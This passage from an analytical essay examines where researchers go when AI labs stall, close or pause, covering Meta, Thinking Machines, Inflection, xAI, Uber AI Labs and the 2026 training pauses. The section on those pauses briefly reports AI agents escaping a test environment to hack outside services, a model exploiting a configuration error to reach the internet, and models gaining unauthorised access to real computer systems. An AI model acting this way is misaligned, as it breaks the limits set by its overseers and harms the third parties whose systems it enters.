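Meta stalled with Llama 4 even though it already had a huge number of chips, so computing power and money are not enough, and something else that changed after April 2025 must have mattered too. The new staff are an obvious candidate, since they brought experience of reasoning models to a company that had none. Another is the reorganisation, which gave one small group the job of rebuilding Meta's methods and could have helped even with the old staff.

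Published research is the most easily overlooked cause of Meta's improvement. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 reasoning model, so by that summer Meta could have learned the basic recipe without hiring anyone from OpenAI. The most dramatic comparison, in which Artificial Analysis scores Muse Spark at 52 and Llama 4 Maverick at 18, is misleading because Maverick was not a reasoning model. Switching to reasoning models raises almost any lab's scores, so Meta would have made part of that gain by catching up with a known technique.

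Other labs were catching up too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. One was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with far less money than Meta, whose Kimi K3 scored 57 that month, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. Moonshot had not hired from American labs on a comparable scale. Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers, which may have helped, but a lab can evidently get close to the frontier without hiring dozens of OpenAI's researchers.

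The case therefore can't give a value for *s*, the speed-up from former staff, but it does put a limit on how fast money, chips and experienced staff together can produce a competitive model. Meta had almost unlimited money, a vast supply of chips and people who had built the leading models, and it still needed about 10 months to release a model within five points of the best. Anthropic took 38 months to match GPT-4, and had to find its chips and most of its staff along the way. Having the chips in place probably accounts for much of the difference, though far more was publicly known in 2025 than in 2021. A rival already at the frontier could use new hires sooner than Meta did, because it would not have to rebuild its methods first.

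### What the other labs lost

The labs Meta hired from kept releasing leading models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after researchers had left it for Meta, and stayed ahead of Meta on each version of the index until September 2026. Meta's Muse Wonder Full overtook OpenAI in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI in second place overall on 17 November. Google regained first place with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, according to a notice from Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic had the highest score in four of the table's five rows.

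The named hires from OpenAI made up less than half a percent of its roughly 3,000 staff at the time. As after the 2020 split, the field gained a strong competitor, and OpenAI remained one.

The hiring drive also suggests that a withdrawing lab's staff might be most useful to a company that is behind. In the earlier example, the leader needs 12 months to reach some level of capability and its nearest rival needs 18. Suppose a third company has plenty of chips but weak methods and would need 30 months. The nearest rival already knows most of what the leader knows, so the leader's former staff may speed it up only slightly. If they doubled the third company's speed, it would get there in 15 months, before the nearest rival, and the delay from the leader stopping would fall from six months to three.

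The third company in that example is much like Meta in the spring of 2025, but it would pay less for the staff than Meta did because it would not have to outbid a thriving employer.

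## Start-up labs that stalled or closed

Most of the researchers Meta tried to recruit in 2025 had good jobs at thriving labs. People at a struggling start-up have less to give up, so their choices better indicate what the staff of a withdrawing lab might do. Thinking Machines Lab, Inflection AI, Adept and xAI all lost most of their founders but stayed open, while Uber closed its AI laboratory.

### How Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its six founders

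Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. By June, before it had a product, the company had raised close to $2 billion from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), the investors valued it at $10 billion before the investment and about $12 billion after it.

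Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. It lets developers fine-tune open models, which means training a finished model a little further to do one kind of task well. Tulloch left for Meta that month. In November investors were discussing a new funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion.

Five people left Thinking Machines Lab in one week of January 2026. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile by the research arm of a venture firm, gives the fullest account of the dispute behind the departures. Zoph, the chief technology officer, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher, disliked the company's direction. They asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions, and she replied that she was unhappy with his recent productivity. The three had already talked to both OpenAI and Meta about joining as a group.

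Murati dismissed Zoph, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him and two others. The two companies disagree about why she dismissed him. Lia Guy, another researcher, followed them to OpenAI. Ian O'Connell also left Murati's company.

Joshua Gross, an engineer who helped build Tinker, had rejoined Meta by April. Weng resigned in the summer, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones.

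| Person | Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta in September 2026, destination unknown |
| Barret Zoph, co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz, co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Lia Guy | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
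| Ian O'Connell | January 2026 | Not reported | |
| Joshua Gross | By April 2026 | Meta | None reported |
| Lilian Weng, co-founder | Summer 2026 | OpenAI, reportedly | None reported |

Five of the eight went to OpenAI and two to Meta. Nobody in the table is known to have gone first to a university, a safety institute or a new company, as the claim about withdrawing labs predicts. The table is incomplete, though. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* cites a Business Insider report that Meta had hired five founding members by April, so the table probably misses three of them. Journalists are also more likely to notice a researcher who joins OpenAI than one who takes a teaching job.

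### What OpenAI got from the people it hired

When Zoph returned to OpenAI, he, Metz and Schoenholz joined the part of the company under Fidji Simo, who was in charge of products, rather than the research division under Mark Chen, although his old job in post-training was the obvious role for him. According to Cadena 3's *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*, Zoph became head of enterprise AI sales and left OpenAI in June, about five months after he arrived.

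CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* reports that Zoph announced on 26 August 2026 that he would be a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. He had previously spent six years at Google Brain. A Google spokesperson said the company looked forward to his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training for Gemini. Fried, citing one unnamed source, reports that Metz started at Meta the same week.

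Three people who had negotiated with OpenAI as a group were working at three different companies within eight months, assuming Schoenholz stayed where he was. Hiring a team together doesn't guarantee that its shared knowledge will stay together. OpenAI also employed one of the best-known specialists in post-training mainly to sell its products. It gained something from him, but his work probably did very little to improve its models.

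In under a year, Thinking Machines' founders took what they knew to OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Zoph and Metz each went to two of those companies. If every researcher from a withdrawing lab changed jobs twice in a year, the lab's methods would reach all of its rivals much sooner than one would expect from first moves alone. Each rival would have less time to learn from each researcher, but some useful knowledge, such as which approaches failed, takes only an afternoon to pass on.

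OpenAI may have had a motive unrelated to the researchers' skills. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote an anonymous former OpenAI researcher who suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, OpenAI made some of its offers partly to weaken a competitor. Staff at a lab that had stopped training new models could then expect somewhat less generous offers, because the lab would no longer be a competitor.

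### Thinking Machines after the departures

Murati replaced the people she lost. Soumith Chintala came from Meta and became chief technology officer. He created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build neural networks. The company had about 130 employees by April 2026, more than four times as many as at launch.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only a small part of itself for each piece of text. The model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and anyone can download it. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab admitted the model was not the best available and presented it as something for firms to fine-tune.

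Inkling came out 17 months after the company's founding. Anthropic took about 15 months and roughly a third of the money to build its first Claude. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Murati's team, because a new company needed far fewer chips to reach the frontier in 2022 than in 2026.

Her company has improved since then but has not caught up. On 6 November it announced Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Anthropic's best model had scored 58 in October, so the new model reached just over half the leader's score, unless Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. Inkling 2 Small is smaller than the first Inkling, and a full-sized successor might do better.

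Investors remained interested in Thinking Machines Lab despite the January departures. When the departures became public, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that backers were unsettled. But by September the company was negotiating again, at a valuation of $40 billion or more according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relays a later report that the round would be $5–6 billion.

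On 9 November, iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that the venture firm Accel would lead a $5 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, and that the round should close that month. Both companies declined to comment. By the start of December, neither had announced that it had closed.

At that point Murati and Schulman were the only founders left. Their company had well over 100 staff, a fine-tuning business and a model that trailed the leaders, and investors were apparently ready to buy shares at more than three times the 2025 price. That increase is modest compared with Anthropic's. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, puts Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in July 2026, about 16 times its level of March 2025. Still, a lab that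 can lose four of its six founders and raise billions within the year is unlikely to close for lack of money, and its remaining staff do not need to look for work at a rival.

### Inflection AI and Microsoft

A small lab's staff can also move almost all at once if a large company pays for it. Inflection AI set the pattern with its licence-and-hire deal, and Character.AI and Google made a similar one five months later.

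Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Their chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly and supportive companion. On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced a new model, Inflection-2.5, and said it came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the computing power for training. Despite its chips, funding and near-frontier model, the company had no clear way to make money from a free chatbot with about a million daily users, far fewer than ChatGPT had.

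Twelve days later Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would run a new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, or about $9 million per Inflection employee. Some $620 million of that was for a licence to Inflection's models, and the rest was for its agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest profit.

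The licence was not exclusive, so Inflection kept its models and could still sell them. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to software for businesses. Before the end of 2024, White said Inflection would no longer try to build the next generation of frontier models. It stopped only because the people who could have continued the work were at Microsoft.

This arrangement would suit the investors in a much larger lab that decided to stop. If the lab's revenue was about to shrink, its staff and the right to use its models would be among the most valuable things it could still offer a competitor. Investors might press for such a deal, which would give the competitor code and model weights that it couldn't get just by hiring staff who resigned. A lab that wanted its withdrawal to last would need owners who could refuse the deal. Anthropic's co-founders might be able to, because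 they hold a voting majority.

Regulators could also intervene. Britain's competition authority investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection and decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology together could amount to a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because it judged Inflection to be a weak competitor. That reasoning would hardly apply to a leading lab, so the authority would have good grounds to intervene if, for example, most of OpenAI's researchers went to Google along with a licence. It would have much less power over several hundred people who simply changed jobs.

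### What Microsoft built with Inflection's team

Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, the new division's first large language model, in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. It trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model first ranked 13th on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Microsoft kept using OpenAI's models for most of its Copilot assistant.

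By that measure the deal transferred very little. Inflection's researchers had claimed to be near GPT-4's level before they left, and their new employer had more money and chips than almost any other company. Yet a year and a half later their model was well behind the best, whereas Meta's new team came close to the leaders in 10 months.

But Microsoft had good reasons not to hurry. It already had access to OpenAI's best models, and its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. The next month Suleyman announced a superintelligence team with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Until then much of the group's work had been on consumer products such as Copilot. The 17 months therefore reflect Microsoft's priorities more than its new researchers' abilities. An employer that hired them to build a frontier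 model would presumably have got one sooner.

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which was building software agents that could operate other computer programs. Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and about two-thirds of the company's roughly 100 employees, and reportedly paid about $330 million to license its technology. Luan then ran an Amazon lab in San Francisco, which in March 2025 released Nova Act, a tool that carries out tasks in a web browser. The team continued much the same project with Amazon's resources, but it did not bring Amazon's general models to the frontier.

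Both buyers were behind in building their own large models and had invested heavily in a frontier lab, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. The staff had joined companies that could treat their own models as a second supply.

### xAI after its founders left

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026. Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left between 2024 and the summer of 2025. The other eight left within about three months at the start of 2026, around the time Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI.

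The departures of xAI's co-founders are better documented than their destinations. Kosic joined OpenAI. Szegedy went to a start-up called Morph and then founded Math Inc., which works on automating mathematics. Babuschkin set up an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. Greg Yang stepped back for health reasons. Haranas counts an xAI co-founder among Anthropic's biggest hires of 2026. News reports at the time mostly gave no destination for the other six.

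Two of the 11 are known to have moved to frontier rivals, a much lower share than at Thinking Machines. The true number may be higher, because people often wait some months before announcing a new job. The founders of xAI were also in an unusual financial position, because they held shares in a company that SpaceX had just bought at a valuation of about $250 billion, and some could afford never to work again. Senior staff at OpenAI or Anthropic might be in the same position if their lab withdrew after a successful share listing, though the withdrawal itself would reduce the value of their shares.

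xAI kept releasing models after all its founders except Musk had left. In spring 2026, observers disagreed about whether it was still a frontier lab. Estimates of its lag ran from three to seven months, which is small for a lab that had lost almost all its founders. In August, 9to5Mac reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.6 and claimed it matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

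xAI kept its code, several hundred other engineers and its data centres in Memphis, which are among the largest in the world. As with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the people who had left had probably shaped some of its 2026 models. Even so, if a lab's capability depended mostly on a few famous people, losing all 11 founders should have hurt xAI more than it did.

Musk wanted to continue, so he hired replacements and put them to work on hardware he already had. If an owner instead decided to stop, and sold or leased out that many chips, a competitor could gain more from the chips than from hiring the departing founders.

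### The closure of Uber AI Labs

The ride-hailing company Uber opened its AI lab in December 2016 by buying the start-up Geometric Intelligence. The lab's researchers studied how neural networks learn and how to evolve them through a process like natural selection. They also wrote Pyro, a widely used programming language for statistical models. The lab did not train general-purpose models close to the best of the time, so it was not a frontier lab.

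On 18 May 2020, after ride bookings had collapsed in the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told staff that the company would cut about 3,000 jobs and wind down its AI lab. The researchers had no say in the decision and no one had bought them as a team, so the closure was more like a sudden withdrawal of support than what happened at Thinking Machines or Inflection.

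The table follows 14 of the lab's researchers from their public careers.

| Where they went first | Researchers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jeff Clune, Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Joel Lehman, Felipe Petroski Such, Kenneth Stanley | 6 |
| Google Brain | Zoubin Ghahramani | 1 |
| Universities and research institutes | Eli Bingham, Martin Jankowiak and Fritz Obermeyer (Broad Institute); Noah Goodman and Piero Molino (Stanford) | 5 |
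| A new non-profit, ML Collective | Rosanne Liu, Jason Yosinski | 2 |

Half of the 14 joined a frontier lab, and none went first to another ordinary company, although Molino later co-founded one. Liu also took a job at Google soon afterwards. The 14 are well-known authors and project leaders, a minority of the people who worked there. Engineers and junior researchers are more likely to have joined other technology firms, so the share of all staff who reached frontier labs was probably well below half. Clune moved to OpenAI in January 2020, four months before the closure, and one or two of the others may also have left a little early.

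Their areas of research largely explain where they went. Clune, Stanley and Lehman worked on open-ended learning, in which a system keeps inventing new problems for itself, and OpenAI was willing to fund that work. Three of Pyro's developers went together to the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, where statistical modelling is in constant demand. Goodman was already a professor at Stanford, so for him the closure meant giving up a second job.

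At OpenAI, Clune, Ecoffet and Huizinga first worked on a system that learned to play Minecraft from videos, which OpenAI published in 2022. Ecoffet, Huizinga and Such were later among the several hundred people OpenAI credited on GPT-4, almost three years after Uber closed the lab. Able researchers from another field may take that long to contribute to a frontier model. Researchers from a frontier lab that withdraws would need much less time, because they would already know the work.

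Some of OpenAI's recruits from Uber didn't stay long. Clune took a university post in Canada in 2021, and Stanley left in 2022 to found a social network. Zoph and Metz, by contrast, went from OpenAI to other large AI companies. The difference may partly reflect pay, which was high at AI labs in 2021 but far lower than it was five years later.

### Why people returned to large labs

Of the seven people who left Thinking Machines and whose destinations are known, at least six went back to a company where they had worked before. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng had been at OpenAI, and Tulloch and Gross had been at Facebook, now Meta. Zoph later moved to Google, where he had also worked before.

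A former employer knows what a person can do, and the person knows the managers and much of the code, so a return is easy to arrange and the person can start quickly. If the pattern held in a withdrawal, many of Anthropic's senior staff would go to OpenAI or Google, and many of OpenAI's would go to Google. But returning researchers would bring less new knowledge. OpenAI already knew most of what Zoph knew when he left in 2024, so it could learn from him only what he had found out over the following 15 months at Thinking Machines, which had not yet trained a large model of its own.

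Money was probably the strongest attraction. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman, and who was in contact with Thinking Machines staff, said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". For some AI researchers, Google and Meta had shortened vesting, the period before employees own the shares they were promised, so that they could turn their shares into cash within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about listing on the stock market within a year or two. Shares in a young start-up might eventually be worth more, or nothing, and were hard to sell in the meantime.

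Keeping a start-up's shares can also turn out to be the better choice. In November 2026 investors were discussing a price for Thinking Machines more than three times that of its last funding round, so those who left in January may have given up a lot of money. They could not have known that at the time, and they had just seen the company's leaders fall out.

Some researchers also feel pressure to take the highest offer now because they expect AI systems to automate much of their work and make their skills less valuable, according to Axios. Someone who believes this has a reason to accept a rival's offer immediately after a withdrawal instead of first spending a year at a university. If the belief is correct, that person would also be less valuable to the rival in the long run.

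The evidence that computing power attracted researchers is weaker here than it was for Noam Shazeer at Google. Kahn and Goldman think a shortage of chips may have contributed to the January departures, but nobody who left Thinking Machines has given that reason on the record. They also mention frustration over an unclear product plan, a problem their source said the company had since resolved. Researchers who wanted to release products quickly had good reason to prefer OpenAI, regardless of how many chips either company had.

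Inflection's and Adept's employees had a simpler choice, because their leaders had already negotiated jobs for most of them. Few people turn down a better-paid job with the same manager and colleagues. Of all these cases, these two came closest to moving a whole lab, and the leaders and investors chose the company it moved to. In a withdrawal, the leaders might well not choose a new employer, and each researcher would have to find a job alone.

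The people who went elsewhere mostly had something specific to go to, such as Goodman's professorship, Szegedy's plan for automated mathematics or the Broad Institute's need for statisticians. Language-model specialists at a withdrawing lab would have fewer such alternatives than Uber's researchers had. Universities cannot supply the computing power their work requires, and the outside jobs that best match their skills are at rival labs. Anyone who wanted to keep them out of frontier work would have to create suitable jobs before the lab stopped.

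## Who left during the training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, largely because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These pauses are the closest any frontier lab has come to holding back out of caution. The staff kept their jobs, unlike Uber's researchers, so the pauses are better evidence of whether people leave a lab that slows down than of where they would go if it stopped for good.

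### What the two companies paused

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

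OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outsiders learned of the resumption only on 23 October.

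Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the pauses that followed and an earlier one in April. Several of these pauses involved training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
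|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its main training environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly inside the company; outside testers had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some environments were still off on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
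| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning because, as Fortune (2026) reported, both companies thought their training environments had contributed to the problem. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that each company paused only the parts of its work that it could not trust until it had added precautions.

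### What the staff did in the meantime

OpenAI has not explained how it reassigned people, but there was plenty to do. The company had to isolate its training systems from the internet, build new monitoring and move each piece of work to more secure machines, starting with safety and alignment. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued in August.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff is better documented, but it began in April, well before the July disclosures. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

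A frontier lab can move people from building models to making them safer, at least for a few months. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved, or whether anyone resigned rather than move. Its staff knew what they had to finish before they could go back. A withdrawing lab would ask people to change jobs permanently, and someone who had spent ten years learning to train models might well refuse.

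OpenAI's new monitoring could matter more to researchers in the long run than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Noam Shazeer left Google soon after it cut his team's chips, and permanently losing computing power to monitoring could make a less careful lab more attractive to researchers like him.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

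In the best-known departure of the autumn, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months working on pre-training at Anthropic, and had moved between the two before either company's summer pause.

He left Anthropic because he thought it was still going too fast, even though it had just paused some of its riskiest training. In his announcement, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He later suggested a temporary ban on improving models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the researcher had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

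He gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, because none vest until an employee has stayed six months and he was two months short. He still had shares in OpenAI. In November he called those shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked having them. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he now plans to work for a non-profit.

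Coxon, a pre-training researcher, left frontier work altogether, which counts against the claim that a lab's staff would simply take its capability to rivals. But he quit over the danger of AI, so colleagues who weren't worried had no reason to follow him, and some who were worried stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, stayed even though he replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best.

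### Dismissals and departures at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It resumed training the same day, but there is no known connection between the two decisions. The Insider, relaying the Associated Press, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an internal review had found a breach of clear rules on handling confidential information, but did not describe the breach. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety or to the three speaking openly.

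In a letter to several of OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. Korbak said OpenAI attributed his dismissal to the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

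Both accounts could be partly true. If Balesni edited documents before passing them on, the dispute may be about whether he removed enough, and only OpenAI and the people involved know what the documents contained. The three did not choose to leave, so their case isn't evidence of how loyal staff are during a pause. But colleagues who believe the researchers may doubt OpenAI's next promise to put safety first.

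David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI in this period. Others had gone earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures in August:

- Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems
- Joshua Achiam, chief futurist
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams
- Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year

Axios did not report where they went or why they left, and some of them may have joined another lab.

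Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports a similar view from an OpenAI investor, who said that AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If they are right, a lab that holds back keeps some researchers it would otherwise lose, which may offset the loss of those who want to move faster. Neither gave numbers.

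### Whether rivals recruited from the pausing labs

Axios, Mills and Curi all wrote about discontent among researchers, but none described a rival recruiting people because their lab had paused, or a capabilities researcher leaving for that reason. Neither did OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have had little reason to mention it. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because someone who resigns over safety often wants the public to know why, while someone who joins a competitor that is running more training has good reason to keep quiet.

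At least one person, Luke Metz, moved from OpenAI to Meta in the last week of August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold or had just restarted. Nobody has linked his move to the pause. He had not been in OpenAI's research division, and recruiting someone so senior usually takes longer than two weeks.

Ordinary turnover would also hide a small effect. If OpenAI loses a tenth of its roughly 4,500 employees each year, about 14 leave in an average 11-day period. Even if the September pause had doubled that number, outsiders might not have noticed the 14 extra resignations, most of them by people no journalist follows.

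### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

The strongest evidence of what staff want is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the letter had 1,134 signatories in July, from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its other employees signed.

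By signing the letter, a large group of people who build these systems showed that they would accept going more slowly. Staff pressure had changed direction since OpenAI's staff revolted against its board in November 2023. According to Curi, researchers at OpenAI helped push it towards supporting regulation in 2026, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. If OpenAI's leaders decided to stop training new models, they would probably meet less resistance from staff now than in 2023.

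But the signatories asked for labs to slow down together, not for their own lab to stop alone, so a signature doesn't show whether someone would join a rival after their own lab withdrew. One person could sign because they think stopping alone achieves nothing, and that belief would also justify joining a rival. Another might sign and be determined never to work on frontier models again if their employer found them too dangerous.

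Signing was also easier than resigning. It probably carried little risk, at least at Anthropic, since some senior leaders had signed too. The 2023 letter named a specific employer, yet it was a poor guide to where its signatories later worked. A signature on a letter about general policy is an even weaker guide to someone's next job, which would depend on who made them an offer, whether their friends were going and how soon they needed an income. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

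The 1,134 people who signed the letter worked at several companies. Even if they had all worked at OpenAI, they would have made up about a quarter of its current staff. The share who signed could be much higher among researchers, who matter most for capability transfer. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or not wanted to sign anything.

### Why few people had reason to leave

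The pauses gave staff little reason to look for another job. The longest complete halt in OpenAI's frontier training lasted 11 days, less time than a lab usually needs to interview a researcher and agree on terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept paying their staff and planned to resume the paused work. An OpenAI researcher who wanted to do reinforcement learning elsewhere in August would have found that Anthropic had just restricted some of the same work.

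The pauses mainly hurt the companies. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Constantin reports that it later said the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". A researcher there could regard the delay as the company's problem and wait for the next run. If the delays became frequent, or OpenAI began to fall behind, researchers would have less reason to wait.

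Above all, the shares kept their value. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion, The Standard reported. Investors had valued it at nearly $1 trillion in July, so its value rose during the pauses even excluding the $81 billion share offering. OpenAI reportedly reached $1.25 trillion in a private funding round the same month. Employees who resigned in August or September would have lost their unvested shares just before the listing, which made most of Coxon's former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

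A pause in 2027 would test Anthropic's staff differently, because once they can sell their shares on the stock market, their savings will depend less on staying. Some could then afford to refuse a rival's offer, but they would also lose less money by accepting one.

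## How much of a researcher's ability moves with the researcher

A rival that hires a lab's researchers may get less from them than the lab did, because people often perform worse after changing employers. Portability is the share of a person's performance that carries over to a new employer. Management scholars and economists have measured it among stock analysts, inventors and medical scientists, whose work leaves better public records than work inside an AI lab.

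### Star analysts who changed banks

Investment banks employ analysts to advise large investors on what to buy. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 of these analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. All had appeared in an annual magazine ranking in which money managers score the analysts who have helped them most. Analysts who change banks usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so a drop in the ranking after a move probably comes from the change of employer.

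In the year after moving, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. It is unclear from the article whether the 20% covers everyone who moved. If it covers only those who did poorly, and the others held steady, the average loss across everyone who moved was about 9%.

The loss also depended on where the analyst went.

| Type of move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
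|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda report in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that analysts' performance fell most when they moved alone or went to a weaker bank. Those who moved with teammates or to a better-equipped bank had no significant decline in the short or long term. They may still have had a modest decline, which is hard to detect in a small group.

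If AI researchers are like analysts, a researcher who moves alone from a frontier lab to an equally well-equipped rival would be somewhat less productive for about two years. One who joined a start-up with few chips would lose more productivity, and for longer. A team that moved together to a strong rival might lose very little.

Within three years, about 36% of the analysts had also left the bank that hired them, and another 29% left in the following two. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz each left OpenAI within eight months of returning to it. That was unusually quick, but moving again is not surprising for people whom several employers want.

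The analysts had chosen to leave, some presumably because they were already unhappy or past their best. Researchers whose lab shut down might see a larger drop in performance.

### What colleagues lose when one of them goes

When a researcher leaves, the people who used to work with them may also do worse. This is hard to measure from ordinary job moves, because partnerships often end when they stop being useful. Some economists have therefore studied researchers' deaths, which end partnerships whether or not they are still useful.

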